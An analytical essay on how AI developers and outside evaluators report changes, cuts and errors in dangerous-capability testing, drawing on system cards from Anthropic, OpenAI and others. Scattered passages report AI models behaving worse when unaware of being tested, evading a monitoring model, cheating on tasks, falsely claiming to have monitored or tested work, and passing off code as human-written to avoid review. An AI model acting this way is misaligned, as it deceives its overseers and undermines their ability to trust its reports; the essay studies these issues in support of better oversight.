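Later reanalyses suggest which of METR's results are most sensitive to such choices. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. A policy that set a threshold in hours would therefore depend heavily on how METR measured human times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*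 (Fithian, 2026) found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially as test suites grow to include longer tasks.

A change of metric or grader is usually the easiest to check because the team can rescore saved outputs, whereas new tasks, budgets and environments require new runs.

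Sometimes a team can't make the comparison. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, because some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the software, and others were too weak when released to affect the trend. It used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and told readers that the resulting trend was a hybrid. Anthropic had no human scores for its new RNA metrics, so it published them without a human comparison and set no new alarm level.

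A team that changes its test method and can't run both versions should say why it can't and which way it expects the change to have moved the scores. "We cut the tool budget from 24 hours to two, could not rerun the previous model, and expect the new scores to be lower" is more useful than "scores are not comparable". Any chart that shows both sets of scores should have a gap between them, because a continuous line would make the change in method look like a change in the models. If a score is just below the alarm level and the change probably lowered it, the team can't use that score to rule out the capability.

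## Tests cut for lack of money, time or staff

An evaluator who runs short of money, time or staff can run fewer trials, give the model less computing power for each attempt, use a cheaper test, or skip the test. These choices affect the evidence differently, though a developer might describe any of them as "limited testing" in a system card.

| Cut | Effect on a dangerous-capability test | Partial remedy |
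|---|---|---|
| Fewer trials or participants | More noise, and rare events go unseen | Publish the wider margin of error |
| Less computing power per attempt | Usually a lower score | Run a few tasks at the full budget |
| Cheaper substitute | A result for a slightly different question | Run both tests on at least one model |
| Test not run | No result | Argue from evidence about another model |

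### Fewer trials

The number of trials matters most when the result is that nothing happened. Suppose a team sends a model harmful requests and counts a failure whenever the model complies. If it fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

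| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing no failures if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

A team could truthfully report "no failures observed" after a full test of 300 trials or a shortened one of 60. If people then sent the released model 100,000 similar requests, the full test's result would be consistent with up to about 1,000 failures and the shortened test's with nearly 5,000. The full test would almost certainly catch a model that complies with one harmful request in 50, but the shortened test would miss it 30% of the time.

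Repeating the same prompts gives less information than the number of trials suggests. Five runs of each of 60 prompts make 300 trials, but if the model nearly always responds to a given prompt in the same way, they give little more information than one run of each. A team that can run only 60 trials should normally use 60 different prompts.

The same applies to capability tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, 15 times. Running every task three times would have saved about as much as running only 18 tasks 15 times each, but dropping the other 71 tasks would have left out most of the test's subject matter.

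A smaller sample makes an average score noisier, which can change the conclusion. Suppose novices succeed at a laboratory planning task 30% of the time without a model and 50% with one. A trial with 100 people in each group has a little over an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 25 in each group, the chance is about 30%.

The small trial is much more likely to find "no significant difference", which the developer may treat as reassuring. Requiring the developer to show that the model helps by less than ten percentage points gives it a reason to recruit enough people, because this is harder to show with a small trial.

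### Weaker attempts and cheaper substitutes

Giving a model less compute usually lowers its score. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% at maximum effort, 61.1% at medium effort with 23% fewer tokens, and 55.1% at low effort with 40% fewer. The software around the model can affect the score even more. On one of Anthropic's AI research tasks, an experimental set-up performed more than twice as well as the standard one.

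More effort does not always raise a model's score. On another test, MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6 scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at maximum effort. A team that has to cut its budget can estimate how much the cut changes the score by running a random tenth of its tasks at the full budget.

Most cuts to a dangerous-capability test, like most mistakes in one, make the result more reassuring. For example, a test that nobody runs can't reveal a dangerous capability. Cuts to checking can instead make the result more alarming, because successes that the model achieved by cheating may stay in the score if nobody has time to read the transcripts.

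A less demanding substitute for a test is harder to judge because its result may look complete. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic did not repeat its staff survey on automated AI research. Instead, it published five examples of the model's mistakes, taken from problems that staff had flagged in about 5,600 sessions of internal use. In one, Claude repeatedly told a user that it was monitoring proposed code changes when it was not.

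Anthropic acknowledges that these examples concern only one of its two criteria for the threshold, whether the model can replace its researchers. A model with serious weaknesses might still speed up research dramatically. The examples also came from flagged problems, so readers can't infer much from them about how often the model did the work well.

### The human studies missing from Sonnet 5's card

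Human studies are among the most expensive tests to replace. In an uplift trial, people attempt a task with a model's help, and evaluators compare their results with those of people who had less help or none. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model to see how useful it would be to an attacker.

Anthropic ran no "resource-intensive evaluations requiring human participants" for Claude Sonnet 5. It gave the reason that Sonnet 5 is no more capable than the company's best models, and did not say in the card that money or staff had run out. Anthropic also did no dedicated red teaming on chemical weapons, ran no new staff survey and did not calculate the combined capability index that it had used for Opus 4.8. Its evidence on biological weapons came from five kinds of automated test.

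The missing studies make little difference to CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, because Anthropic applied the CB-1 protections anyway. They matter more for CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 had not crossed it. Anthropic based this on a comparison with Opus 4.8 and repeated its earlier conclusion about that model.

Anthropic had left the same human studies out of its assessment of Opus 4.8 a month earlier and repeated its conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview. Of the three models, Anthropic had assessed only Mythos Preview with expert red teaming and uplift trials.

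The automated results broadly support calling Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower on the virology questions (0.45 against 0.47) and evaded DNA screening for five pathogens instead of seven. It scored slightly higher on the first long virology task (0.79 against 0.77) and, with several exceptions, was better at predicting whether modified virus shells would assemble. Mythos Preview, the fully tested model, scored 0.57 on the virology questions and 0.81 on the long task, so comparing Sonnet 5 with it directly would have supported the same conclusion on those two tests.

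In the earlier card, Anthropic explained the lack of chemical red teaming more fully than the other cuts. Chemical red teamers had found that Mythos Preview saved time by combining published research, but that its reasoning was sometimes careless enough to cause failure. Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview overall on the biological tests or on a test of organic chemistry, so Anthropic argued that the earlier findings set an upper limit on Opus 4.8's chemical risk. The Sonnet 5 card says that chemical red teaming was not done but gives no specific reason.

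Whether these omissions were deviations depends on the plan. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic lists uplift trials and expert red teaming among its usual sources of evidence and gives no exceptions. In the matching paragraph of the Sonnet 5 card, it adds that it may omit "high-effort forms of investigation like uplift trials" for models that do not push the frontier. Anthropic had therefore written an exception into its process by the time it published that card, though "may" leaves it free to decide case by case.

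Neither card gives the date of the decision to skip the studies. If Anthropic decided after seeing the automated scores, its approach resembled the UK AI Security Institute's tiers, in which quick tests help determine whether slower ones follow. If it decided beforehand, it relied on a forecast of the model's ability, which the automated scores could then support or contradict.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected mildly to the reduced testing of Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), his review of the system card, he argued that it was important to "have good habits and get the reps in". But he accepted there was enough evidence that the model would not add substantially to biological and similar risks in a world that would soon have Mythos too.

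Each human study lets a developer check whether its cheap automated tests still predict how much a model helps people. A developer that studies only its strongest models can make this check less often. But few people can judge a plan for a biological weapon, and a study of Sonnet 5 might have taken them away from a more dangerous model. Occasionally running a human study on a weaker model would be a reasonable compromise.

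### Arguing from a stronger model

If full testing shows that one model is below a threshold, and a second model is no more capable in any relevant way, then the second model is below the threshold too. But it is hard to show that the second model is no more capable when the developer skipped the most informative tests.

The remaining tests can stand in for a missing study only if they rank the models in the same order as that study would have. Results from early 2026 suggest that they may not. Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 across a suite of biology tasks, but Anthropic found it slightly less helpful in an expert uplift trial, where participants using it made a slightly higher number of critical errors.

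In the trial, Opus 4.5 helped people slightly more than Opus 4.6 did. If Anthropic had run the trial on Opus 4.6 alone, it might have assumed from the automated biology tasks that Opus 4.5 would help no more than Opus 4.6. The difference could be due to chance, so it does not discredit automated tests, but it is a reason not to rely on them for close comparisons.

The tests also need to be hard enough to distinguish between the models. In the sequence-design part of one long virology task, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored the maximum of 1.00, so that result cannot show which is more capable. Mowshowitz was similarly concerned that models had reached the limits of many of the tests in the card.

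The argument is strongest when the new model is behind on every test. On automated AI research, Sonnet 5 trailed Mythos 5 on all five tasks Anthropic reported, often by a wide margin. For example, it sped up language-model training 26-fold, compared with 70-fold for Mythos 5. A small error in any one test would not change the order.

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview was less one-sided. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did worse on seven of nine general life-science tasks, tied on one and did better on one. Opus 4.8 also led on the DNA-screening and RNA-prediction tests, where Anthropic blamed a faulty grader and turned to a new metric. Each lead a developer must explain away makes the comparison less convincing, even if the explanation is plausible.

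The stronger model's own result must also be clear. Anthropic was uncertain how much Mythos Preview could help existing experts, and it carried that uncertainty over to Opus 4.8 and then to Sonnet 5. More comparisons with other models cannot resolve it.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one is risky because small differences can add up. Suppose a developer calls a new model "comparable" if it scores no more than two points above its predecessor. After five releases, the latest model could be ten points above the last fully tested one. Statisticians call a similar drift in a series of non-inferiority trials "biocreep". Comparing every new model directly with the last fully tested one avoids the problem. The developer also has to compare specific abilities. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, for example, could be true even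 if Opus 5 is better at something dangerous.

This reasoning does not apply to a model's behaviour, because a weaker model may refuse fewer harmful requests or mislead its users more often. Anthropic ran separate tests of Sonnet 5's alignment and safeguards. It found that Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than Anthropic's more capable recent models, so it could not have inferred Sonnet 5's behaviour from theirs.

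Two models with identical abilities can also pose different risks if many more people use one of them. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 to the general public but had not done so with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 therefore covers extra risks, including that the model could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments.

Mowshowitz also warned about "double counting", in which a developer might withhold a strong model because it is too dangerous, then justify taking fewer precautions with a weaker model by pointing out that the strong one is worse. He did not think this had happened with Opus 4.8, because he understood that Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview acceptable except for its hacking ability. Comparison with a more dangerous model can justify fewer precautions only if that model was itself below the threshold in question.

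### Working to a launch date

A lack of time is harder to spot than a missing study because it can weaken many tests slightly. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 contains a rare acknowledgement of this problem. The company gave a nearly finished draft of the card's alignment section to another model, Mythos Preview, and published that model's review.

*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) quotes the review, in which Mythos Preview wrote that the assessment "was assembled under real time pressure" and that its authors would have liked longer to resolve some open questions. It added that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic replied that it broadly agreed with these limitations.

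The open questions concerned evaluation awareness in particular. When researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal signs of recognising a test, deception increased slightly more than in earlier models. More time might have helped Anthropic explain why.

Mythos Preview's review is weak evidence by itself, partly because the reviewer was Anthropic's own model. According to Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), Anthropic also asked the model whether the section accurately summarised the company's internal investigations, not whether those investigations were good enough. The company's agreement is therefore stronger evidence than the review. But the quoted remarks do not identify a test that Anthropic shortened or skipped, so readers cannot tell which results to trust less.

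The Opus 4.6 card reports that Anthropic staff used the model to debug the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could use this access to influence its own evaluation, and that rushed teams might accept code they did not fully understand.

Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. That reasoning is partly circular if it relied on any results from software the model had helped to fix. The model could also have lowered its own score by mistake, and a tired engineer might not have noticed.

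The pace of releases makes long studies difficult. Anthropic published its system cards for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on 16 April, 28 May, 30 June and 24 July 2026, which are 42, 33 and 24 days apart. A two-month uplift trial would not fit into any of those gaps unless the company began it on an early snapshot of the model.

One criterion in CONSERVE, the checklist for disrupted clinical trials, is whether the cause of a change was outside the investigators' control. A long power failure or a sudden government order could meet this criterion. A launch date that the developer chose does not, because the developer can move it, even if a rival's launch makes waiting more expensive.

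Readers of the card should treat the launch deadline as the company's choice, even if the staff who run the tests have no say over it, because the company publishes the card and benefits from the launch. An outside evaluator whose access ends after a week is in a different position, because someone else set that limit.

Launching without a test can still be reasonable. Delaying Sonnet 5 by two months for a trial that would probably have confirmed the existing conclusion might have achieved little. In such a case, the developer should say that it chose to skip the test and explain why it thought the test was not worth the delay.

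Some tests are cut partly because of events outside the developer's control and partly because of the developer's own decisions. Suppose a cloud provider's outage takes up four days of a two-week evaluation, and the developer launches on schedule with two tests missing, although it could have delayed the launch by four days.

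## Changes during testing by outside evaluators

The developer of a model decides when an outside evaluator's access starts and ends, which snapshot the evaluator receives and which safeguards are on, and it can change any of these during the tests. An evaluator can therefore follow its plan exactly and still get weaker evidence than it intended. The developer may also have some control over what the evaluator publishes.

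### A new version halfway through

OpenAI changed GPT-6.2 Astra partway through SecureBio's tests, and SecureBio gives the dates. It received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied new versions with updated safeguards on 6 November. SecureBio sent its final report a week later, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The new versions came after SecureBio found that the model almost never refused to help evade DNA screening when OpenAI's external filters were off. Earlier pre-release models had refused every time. In some cases the model replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which could still teach someone a method that works on dangerous sequences. Versions with the full set of public safeguards refused every request throughout testing, so the fault mattered mainly for people who get past the filters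 or whom OpenAI trusts to work without them.

All the versions shared one underlying snapshot and differed only in their safeguards, so readers can tell which results still apply. Excluding refusals, scores on the virology questions ranged from about 59% to 62% across four versions. The early refusal rate applies to a version that OpenAI has since replaced. If OpenAI had supplied a newly trained snapshot, SecureBio would also have had to repeat its capability tests, with a week left.

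The updated version refused every test request, which is good news, but OpenAI knew which behaviour it had to fix, and such a fix can fail on similar requests. Requests written after 6 November would be a better check.

A newly trained snapshot can also change capability scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small company network. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. A later snapshot succeeded in six of ten, according to the news article *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

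Chance could explain that gap. If two equally capable snapshots had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, their success counts would differ by at least three about 37% of the time. But the later snapshot also completed a second simulation that no model had completed before, which suggests a real improvement. An evaluator who pooled the two sets of attempts would report a 45% success rate, which might not be accurate for either snapshot.

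### Who should report which change

Readers need information from both the evaluator and the developer. The evaluator knows what it received and what it did, but often only the developer knows why it changed something or how the tested version differs from the released one.

| Change | The evaluator should report | The developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot or safeguards supplied midway | The date, and which results come from which version | What it changed and why, and how the released version differs |
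| Access ends early | Planned and actual time, and the tests it dropped | When and why it shortened access |
| Tool or type of access withheld | What it asked for and could not test | Whether its own staff had that access |
| Text changed before publication | Who could demand changes, and whether any affected the findings | Its grounds for each change |
| Evaluator's own error or change of plan | What happened and the likely effect | The same facts, wherever it cites the result |

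A short access period is a deviation only if the evaluator had planned on a longer one. An evaluator that expected one week and got one week has a limitation to report. If it expected two weeks but got one, readers also need to know that, because the evaluator may have had to choose which tests to drop.

Evaluators also change plans for their own reasons. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents acted against real people during one of its hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of runs and a review of how it designs tests. It announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its work.

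OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, during that pause. If a card published in those weeks lacks a hacking test because the evaluator had stopped running it, a reader might suspect the developer of refusing access. AISI was the right body to disclose the pause, but a developer whose model missed a test because of it should say so in the card.

### The setup error at the UK AI Security Institute

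In December 2026, AISI disclosed a mistake of its own when it published results for three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) explains that the test measures whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a carefully designed network where nobody has planted one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

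Thesis9's news explainer *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. The models had no login credentials, but AISI likened their situation to "assumed compromise", in which an intruder already has a foothold in the company's systems when the test begins.

AISI kept the results but changed its description of what they measured. In the next version of the network, it plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately. It also disclosed that the models' hacking safeguards were off, that no security team was watching the network, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault had cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs.

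This mistake gave the models a head start, so it probably made them look more dangerous, unlike most mistakes in dangerous-capability tests. How much it matters depends on the claim that the results are used to support.

| Claim | What the results support |
|---|---|
| The two Astra models can take over this network from a foothold inside it | Well supported |
| They can break in from outside | Not tested |
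| GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more cheaply than GPT-6 Astra | Supported, if both had the same head start |
| GPT-5.6 Sol could not complete the attack under these conditions | Supported, and more strongly if it had the head start too |
| The models could do this without a security team stopping them | Not tested |

The lost run makes little difference. If it had failed, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, or 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 78%. But all the runs used the same network with the same misconfiguration, so more of them would be little help in predicting how the models would perform on other networks.

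AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of "Critical" for hacking, the top tier in the company's safety framework. One of OpenAI's criteria is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. The error weakens the evidence for this criterion, because a model that begins with a foothold skips an early part of the attack. AISI's conclusion is still reasonable, since real attackers can often get a foothold in other ways, such as by deceiving an employee. If the error did inflate the rating, it would lead to more caution than necessary.

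AISI also says that readers should treat the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Because of the error, this is sensible only for attacks that begin inside the network, where better prompting or more time might have improved the models' performance. The models might do worse in attacks that begin outside it.

Rerunning the test from the intended starting point would settle much of this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was about $168, so 12 more runs would cost roughly $2,000 in computing. AISI would also need staff time, a corrected network and OpenAI's permission to keep using versions without safeguards.

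AISI's disclosure was good, but one more sentence in the abstract of its technical report would have made it more prominent. The abstract mentions the disabled safeguards but not the head start, so anyone who reads only the abstract will assume that the models started where AISI had planned.

OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-deployment version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the company had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help. AISI could say which safeguards were off during its tests, but OpenAI was better placed to explain what it had changed by launch.

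### Access that evaluators do not get

Developers decide whether to give outside evaluators access, and they usually provide less than their own staff have. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing research institute AVERI, argues that this limited access has become a serious problem for tests of deception. Models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers cannot tell how much of its good behaviour is due to recognising the test.

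In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo measured how often the o3 model took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned about being tested. In a separate comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Both changes required editing the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which ordinary access does not allow. An evaluator without that ability would have reported 13.2% and could not have found the 24.2% rate.

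These numbers come from one model, and editing its reasoning may affect its behaviour in other ways. Apollo also has a stake in the answer, since it would use the extra access itself. But the edits changed the result in both directions, as one would expect if awareness of the test was affecting behaviour.

Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have at least the model's raw chain of thought, versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to fine-tune the model, and readings of its internal activity. Evaluators should also get an equivalent of any access the developer relied on in its own tests, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This rule would also make reporting easier, because developers would have to give a reason for each gap between internal and external access.

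METR (2026) reports that OpenAI provided the final snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk for its evaluation. The list covers two of Apollo's four minimum items and does not mention fine-tuning or internal activity. METR needed these less than Apollo would because it was mainly estimating the model's time horizon. Cheating turned out to be the main difficulty in the evaluation, and the chain of thought is useful for spotting it.

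Evaluators sometimes decide that they don't have enough access and time for a formal assessment. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research tested early snapshots of the model and found that it often said it was being tested. Apollo expected useful experiments to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. The card tells readers not to count the preliminary testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

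The developer's card was right to report the declined assessment. If it had said only that "Apollo Research tested the model and found no serious misalignment", that could have been literally true but would have misled readers. Apollo's own post in May mentions Opus 4.6 as a model that recognised tests but does not mention the declined assessment, so the developer's card is more informative on this point.

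Developers usually give outside evaluators' work much less space in their cards than their own. In OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, Apollo's alignment evaluation takes up less than a page and AISI's about two, while one subsection on whether the model can evade monitoring takes up about twelve. A summary that short is likely to include the finding but omit the dates, the model snapshot and the limits on access. A link to the evaluator's full report would help, if the evaluator is free to publish one.

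### Who approves the report

In a note on independence at the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR says it did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

Some kind of review is reasonable because an evaluator may have seen trade secrets or learned how to get past a safeguard, and could reveal something harmful by mistake. But a right to approve the whole text goes further than a right to remove secrets, and a communications team has to consider the company's reputation. Readers of an approved report cannot tell whether the developer asked for no changes, removed a trade secret or softened a conclusion.

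The published text reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often, so OpenAI evidently did not block every unfavourable finding, though it may still have changed some of the text.

The larger risk is that a report never appears. Suppose outsiders carry out 100 assessments and 20 produce alarming results. If developers block half of the alarming reports and none of the others, readers will see 90 reports, of which ten, or 11%, are alarming. Each published report could still be accurate. If every assessment were added to a public list when it started, readers could at least see that ten reports were missing. Some reports go missing for innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff to write them up, so the list would need a space for the reason.

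A fairer arrangement would give the developer a fixed time to request the removal of specific secrets or hazardous details, and leave the conclusions to the evaluator. The evaluator could then state how many passages it removed and whether any of them affected its findings. If it disagreed with a removal, it could say so without revealing the content.

Evaluators have begun to set common standards for their independence. SecureBio aims to follow AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments, along with guidelines from the AI Evaluator Forum. Its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra reviews the work against AEF-1. The report also states that OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, but that SecureBio kept control of its methods. This is more than most evaluators have offered, although SecureBio reviewed its own compliance. A voluntary standard among evaluators also does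 not bind the developer that grants access.

### Audit cards

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a standard way to report the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card can be a separate document or part of a system card. It covers six subjects:

- **Who:** the evaluators' expertise and background.
- **What:** the scope and purpose of the evaluation, and when its findings will be out of date.
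- **How:** the methods, and how to interpret the scores.
- **Access and resources:** which version the evaluators could use, with how much time, money and computing power.
- **Integrity:** how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them.
- **Review:** who checked the work, and how to request corrections.

For all six, the evaluators should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

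Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, to see what evaluators already reported. Each report got zero, one or two points per subject. The average was 1.25 for scope, but 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Seven reports included any details of access or resources. Three included information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, mostly concerning the people hired to provide human scores for comparison. None specified when its findings would expire.

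The scores measure how complete a report's explanations are, so a report can earn full marks for review by stating that there was none and explaining why. The survey is small and now fairly old. Most of the 20 reports lacked the kind of information that METR's note on approval and SecureBio's dates provide.

An expiry condition would be especially useful when a developer changes a model during testing. An evaluator could state that its refusal results apply only until the developer changes the safeguards, and its capability results only until the developer trains the model further. Under that rule, SecureBio's first refusal results would have expired on 6 November, while its virology scores would still have applied.

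A card completed only at the end could still miss a change. It might correctly name the final snapshot and list three weeks of access, but omit that the snapshot arrived two days before the deadline. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer guidance on timing, and the paper recommends reporting how long evaluators took. Giving the start and end dates for each version would be more informative and hardly any more work.

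Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that fuller reporting takes time from evaluators who already have little, and that readers may be unable to verify what a card contains. Dates and versions take the least time to report, since the evaluator already has them in its logs and emails. They are also easy to check, because the developer has its own record of when it granted access. Contract terms are harder to report, because a non-disclosure agreement may cover them. An evaluator would have to get the right to disclose them before signing, when it knows least about what it will find.

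## How current system cards record changes

Most people learn about an evaluation only from the developer's system card, so they will probably never hear about a change that the developer leaves out. In a good card, the developer would report whether there was a plan before testing, which tests it dropped, which metrics it changed, why it made any cuts and how many runs it excluded. It would also log any edits made after publication.

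### Six questions for each developer

The table applies these questions to cards from three developers. "Not established" means there was no good evidence either way, so it should not count against the developer.

| Question | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a prior plan? | Partly: alarm levels carried over from earlier cards | Partly: alarm levels for biological tests | Not established |
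| Are dropped tests named? | Some: a hacking test and a set of AI research tasks | Some: two biological design tests, with final scores | Not established |
| Are changed metrics flagged? | Yes for the virology questions, with old and new scores | Yes for ExploitBench, with the likely effect | Not established |
| Are cuts explained? | Yes for the AI research tasks | Partly for the biological design tests: a flaw in one contributed to the decision | Not established |
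| Are excluded runs counted? | Not stated, but the totals match the design on two hacking tests | Not established | Not established |
| Are later edits logged? | No log in this card, but logs in several earlier ones | Yes, including corrected HealthBench scores | Not established |

There was too little evidence to answer any of the questions for current cards from Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer models since September (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, for example, is dated 9 November 2026), and the cards for those models may differ.

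The evidence on Google is thin and a year old. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro was brief and described many tests without giving the results. He added that Anthropic's much longer card for Opus 4.5 also omitted results in several cases. Readers can at least ask for a missing result if the card names the test.

Some of the evidence behind the September Claude card is also private. METR, which assessed the model's ability to do AI research, says in Anthropic's card that it used one source it could not disclose. Anthropic refers to internal measures of research speed, many of which it redacted from its public risk report. Readers can't check this evidence, but they know it exists and roughly what it was used for.

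Earlier system cards can serve as part of the plan for a later evaluation. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1's virology test results against alarm levels it had already published for previous models, so readers can be fairly sure it did not choose those levels after seeing the new scores. But they can't tell how many snapshots or runs Anthropic had planned.

Readers can sometimes check for missing runs by comparing the number a test's design calls for with the number reported. On ExploitBench, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 five attempts at each of 41 software flaws under two sets of conditions, for 410 runs, and it reports 222 full successes out of 410. On a test of attacks on the Firefox browser, Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of 50 starting points, for 250 runs, and it reports 245 successes out of 250. Neither total is missing any runs, though Anthropic could have repeated runs that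 crashed without mentioning it.

One of the three ExploitBench metrics uses three randomly chosen attempts out of the five at each flaw. Anthropic doesn't explain why it left out the other two attempts. Choosing at random stops a team from picking the most convenient attempts, provided the team draws only once.

### Three changes in the September card

Anthropic updated its software for the virology questions so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings. It ran two older models on both versions.

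| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 0.58 |

Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful for CB-1, its threshold for known weapons. That seems right, since every score is more than double the alarm level of 0.221. But the two older models swap places, so the test is a poor guide to which of them knows more virology. Without the table, a reader might have compared Mythos 5.1's new score of 0.58 with Mythos 5's old score of 0.56 and seen an improvement, when the new version shows a slight decline.

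The second change concerns LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can complete a covert task without a monitoring model noticing. Anthropic had upgraded the monitor it uses in practice from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 evaded the new monitor in 22% of attempts with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Claude Mythos Preview, the earlier model used for comparison, had evaded the old monitor in 15% of attempts in both settings.

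Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview was when the company deployed it. Testing each model against the monitor in use at the time is a sensible way to check whether oversight is keeping up. But with thinking off, the evasion rate rose by almost half despite the better monitor, which makes the conclusion look somewhat generous. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 performed 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview on this test, so readers can see that the upgraded monitor hides part of the model's improvement.

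The third change is in the grading of ExploitGym, a new hacking test in the September card. The test gives credit only if the model exploits the flaw it was told to use. An AI judge decides this, and Anthropic used each model to judge its own attempts, so the grader changes from one bar of the chart to the next. A newer model's score will understate its improvement if it is a stricter judge than the older models, and overstate it if it is more lenient. Anthropic discloses that the models judged themselves but gives no scores from a common judge. Having one model judge all the saved attempts would show whether the choice of judge affects the scores.

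### What disappeared between two Claude cards

Comparing successive cards can reveal tests that a developer stopped reporting. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and the card for their successors 12 weeks later.

| In the June card | In the September card | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws | Retired | Models had become too good at it |
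| Automated AI research tasks | Not run | Recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them |
| Five detailed examples of the model's mistakes at work | General summary only | None, though Anthropic mentions that it quotes no examples |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of hacking ability | Absent from the section on hacking ability | None in that section |
| Alignment tests, including lying about identity and hiding a secret password | No headings | Not established |
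| SWE-bench Verified and about 20 other general capability benchmarks | No headings | Not established |

The first two explanations are good. Anthropic says the AI research tasks no longer significantly affected its decisions about thresholds, which fits what it had already written about those tasks. It also introduced a harder hacking test, ExploitGym, when it retired CyberGym. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw, while ExploitGym tests whether it can turn one into a working attack, so scores on the two are not comparable.

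The missing examples matter because a general summary, though it may cover more cases, gives readers no way to judge how serious they were. In June, Anthropic described a case in which Claude claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not, and another in which it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. In September, Anthropic reported more generally that the model often states guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is.

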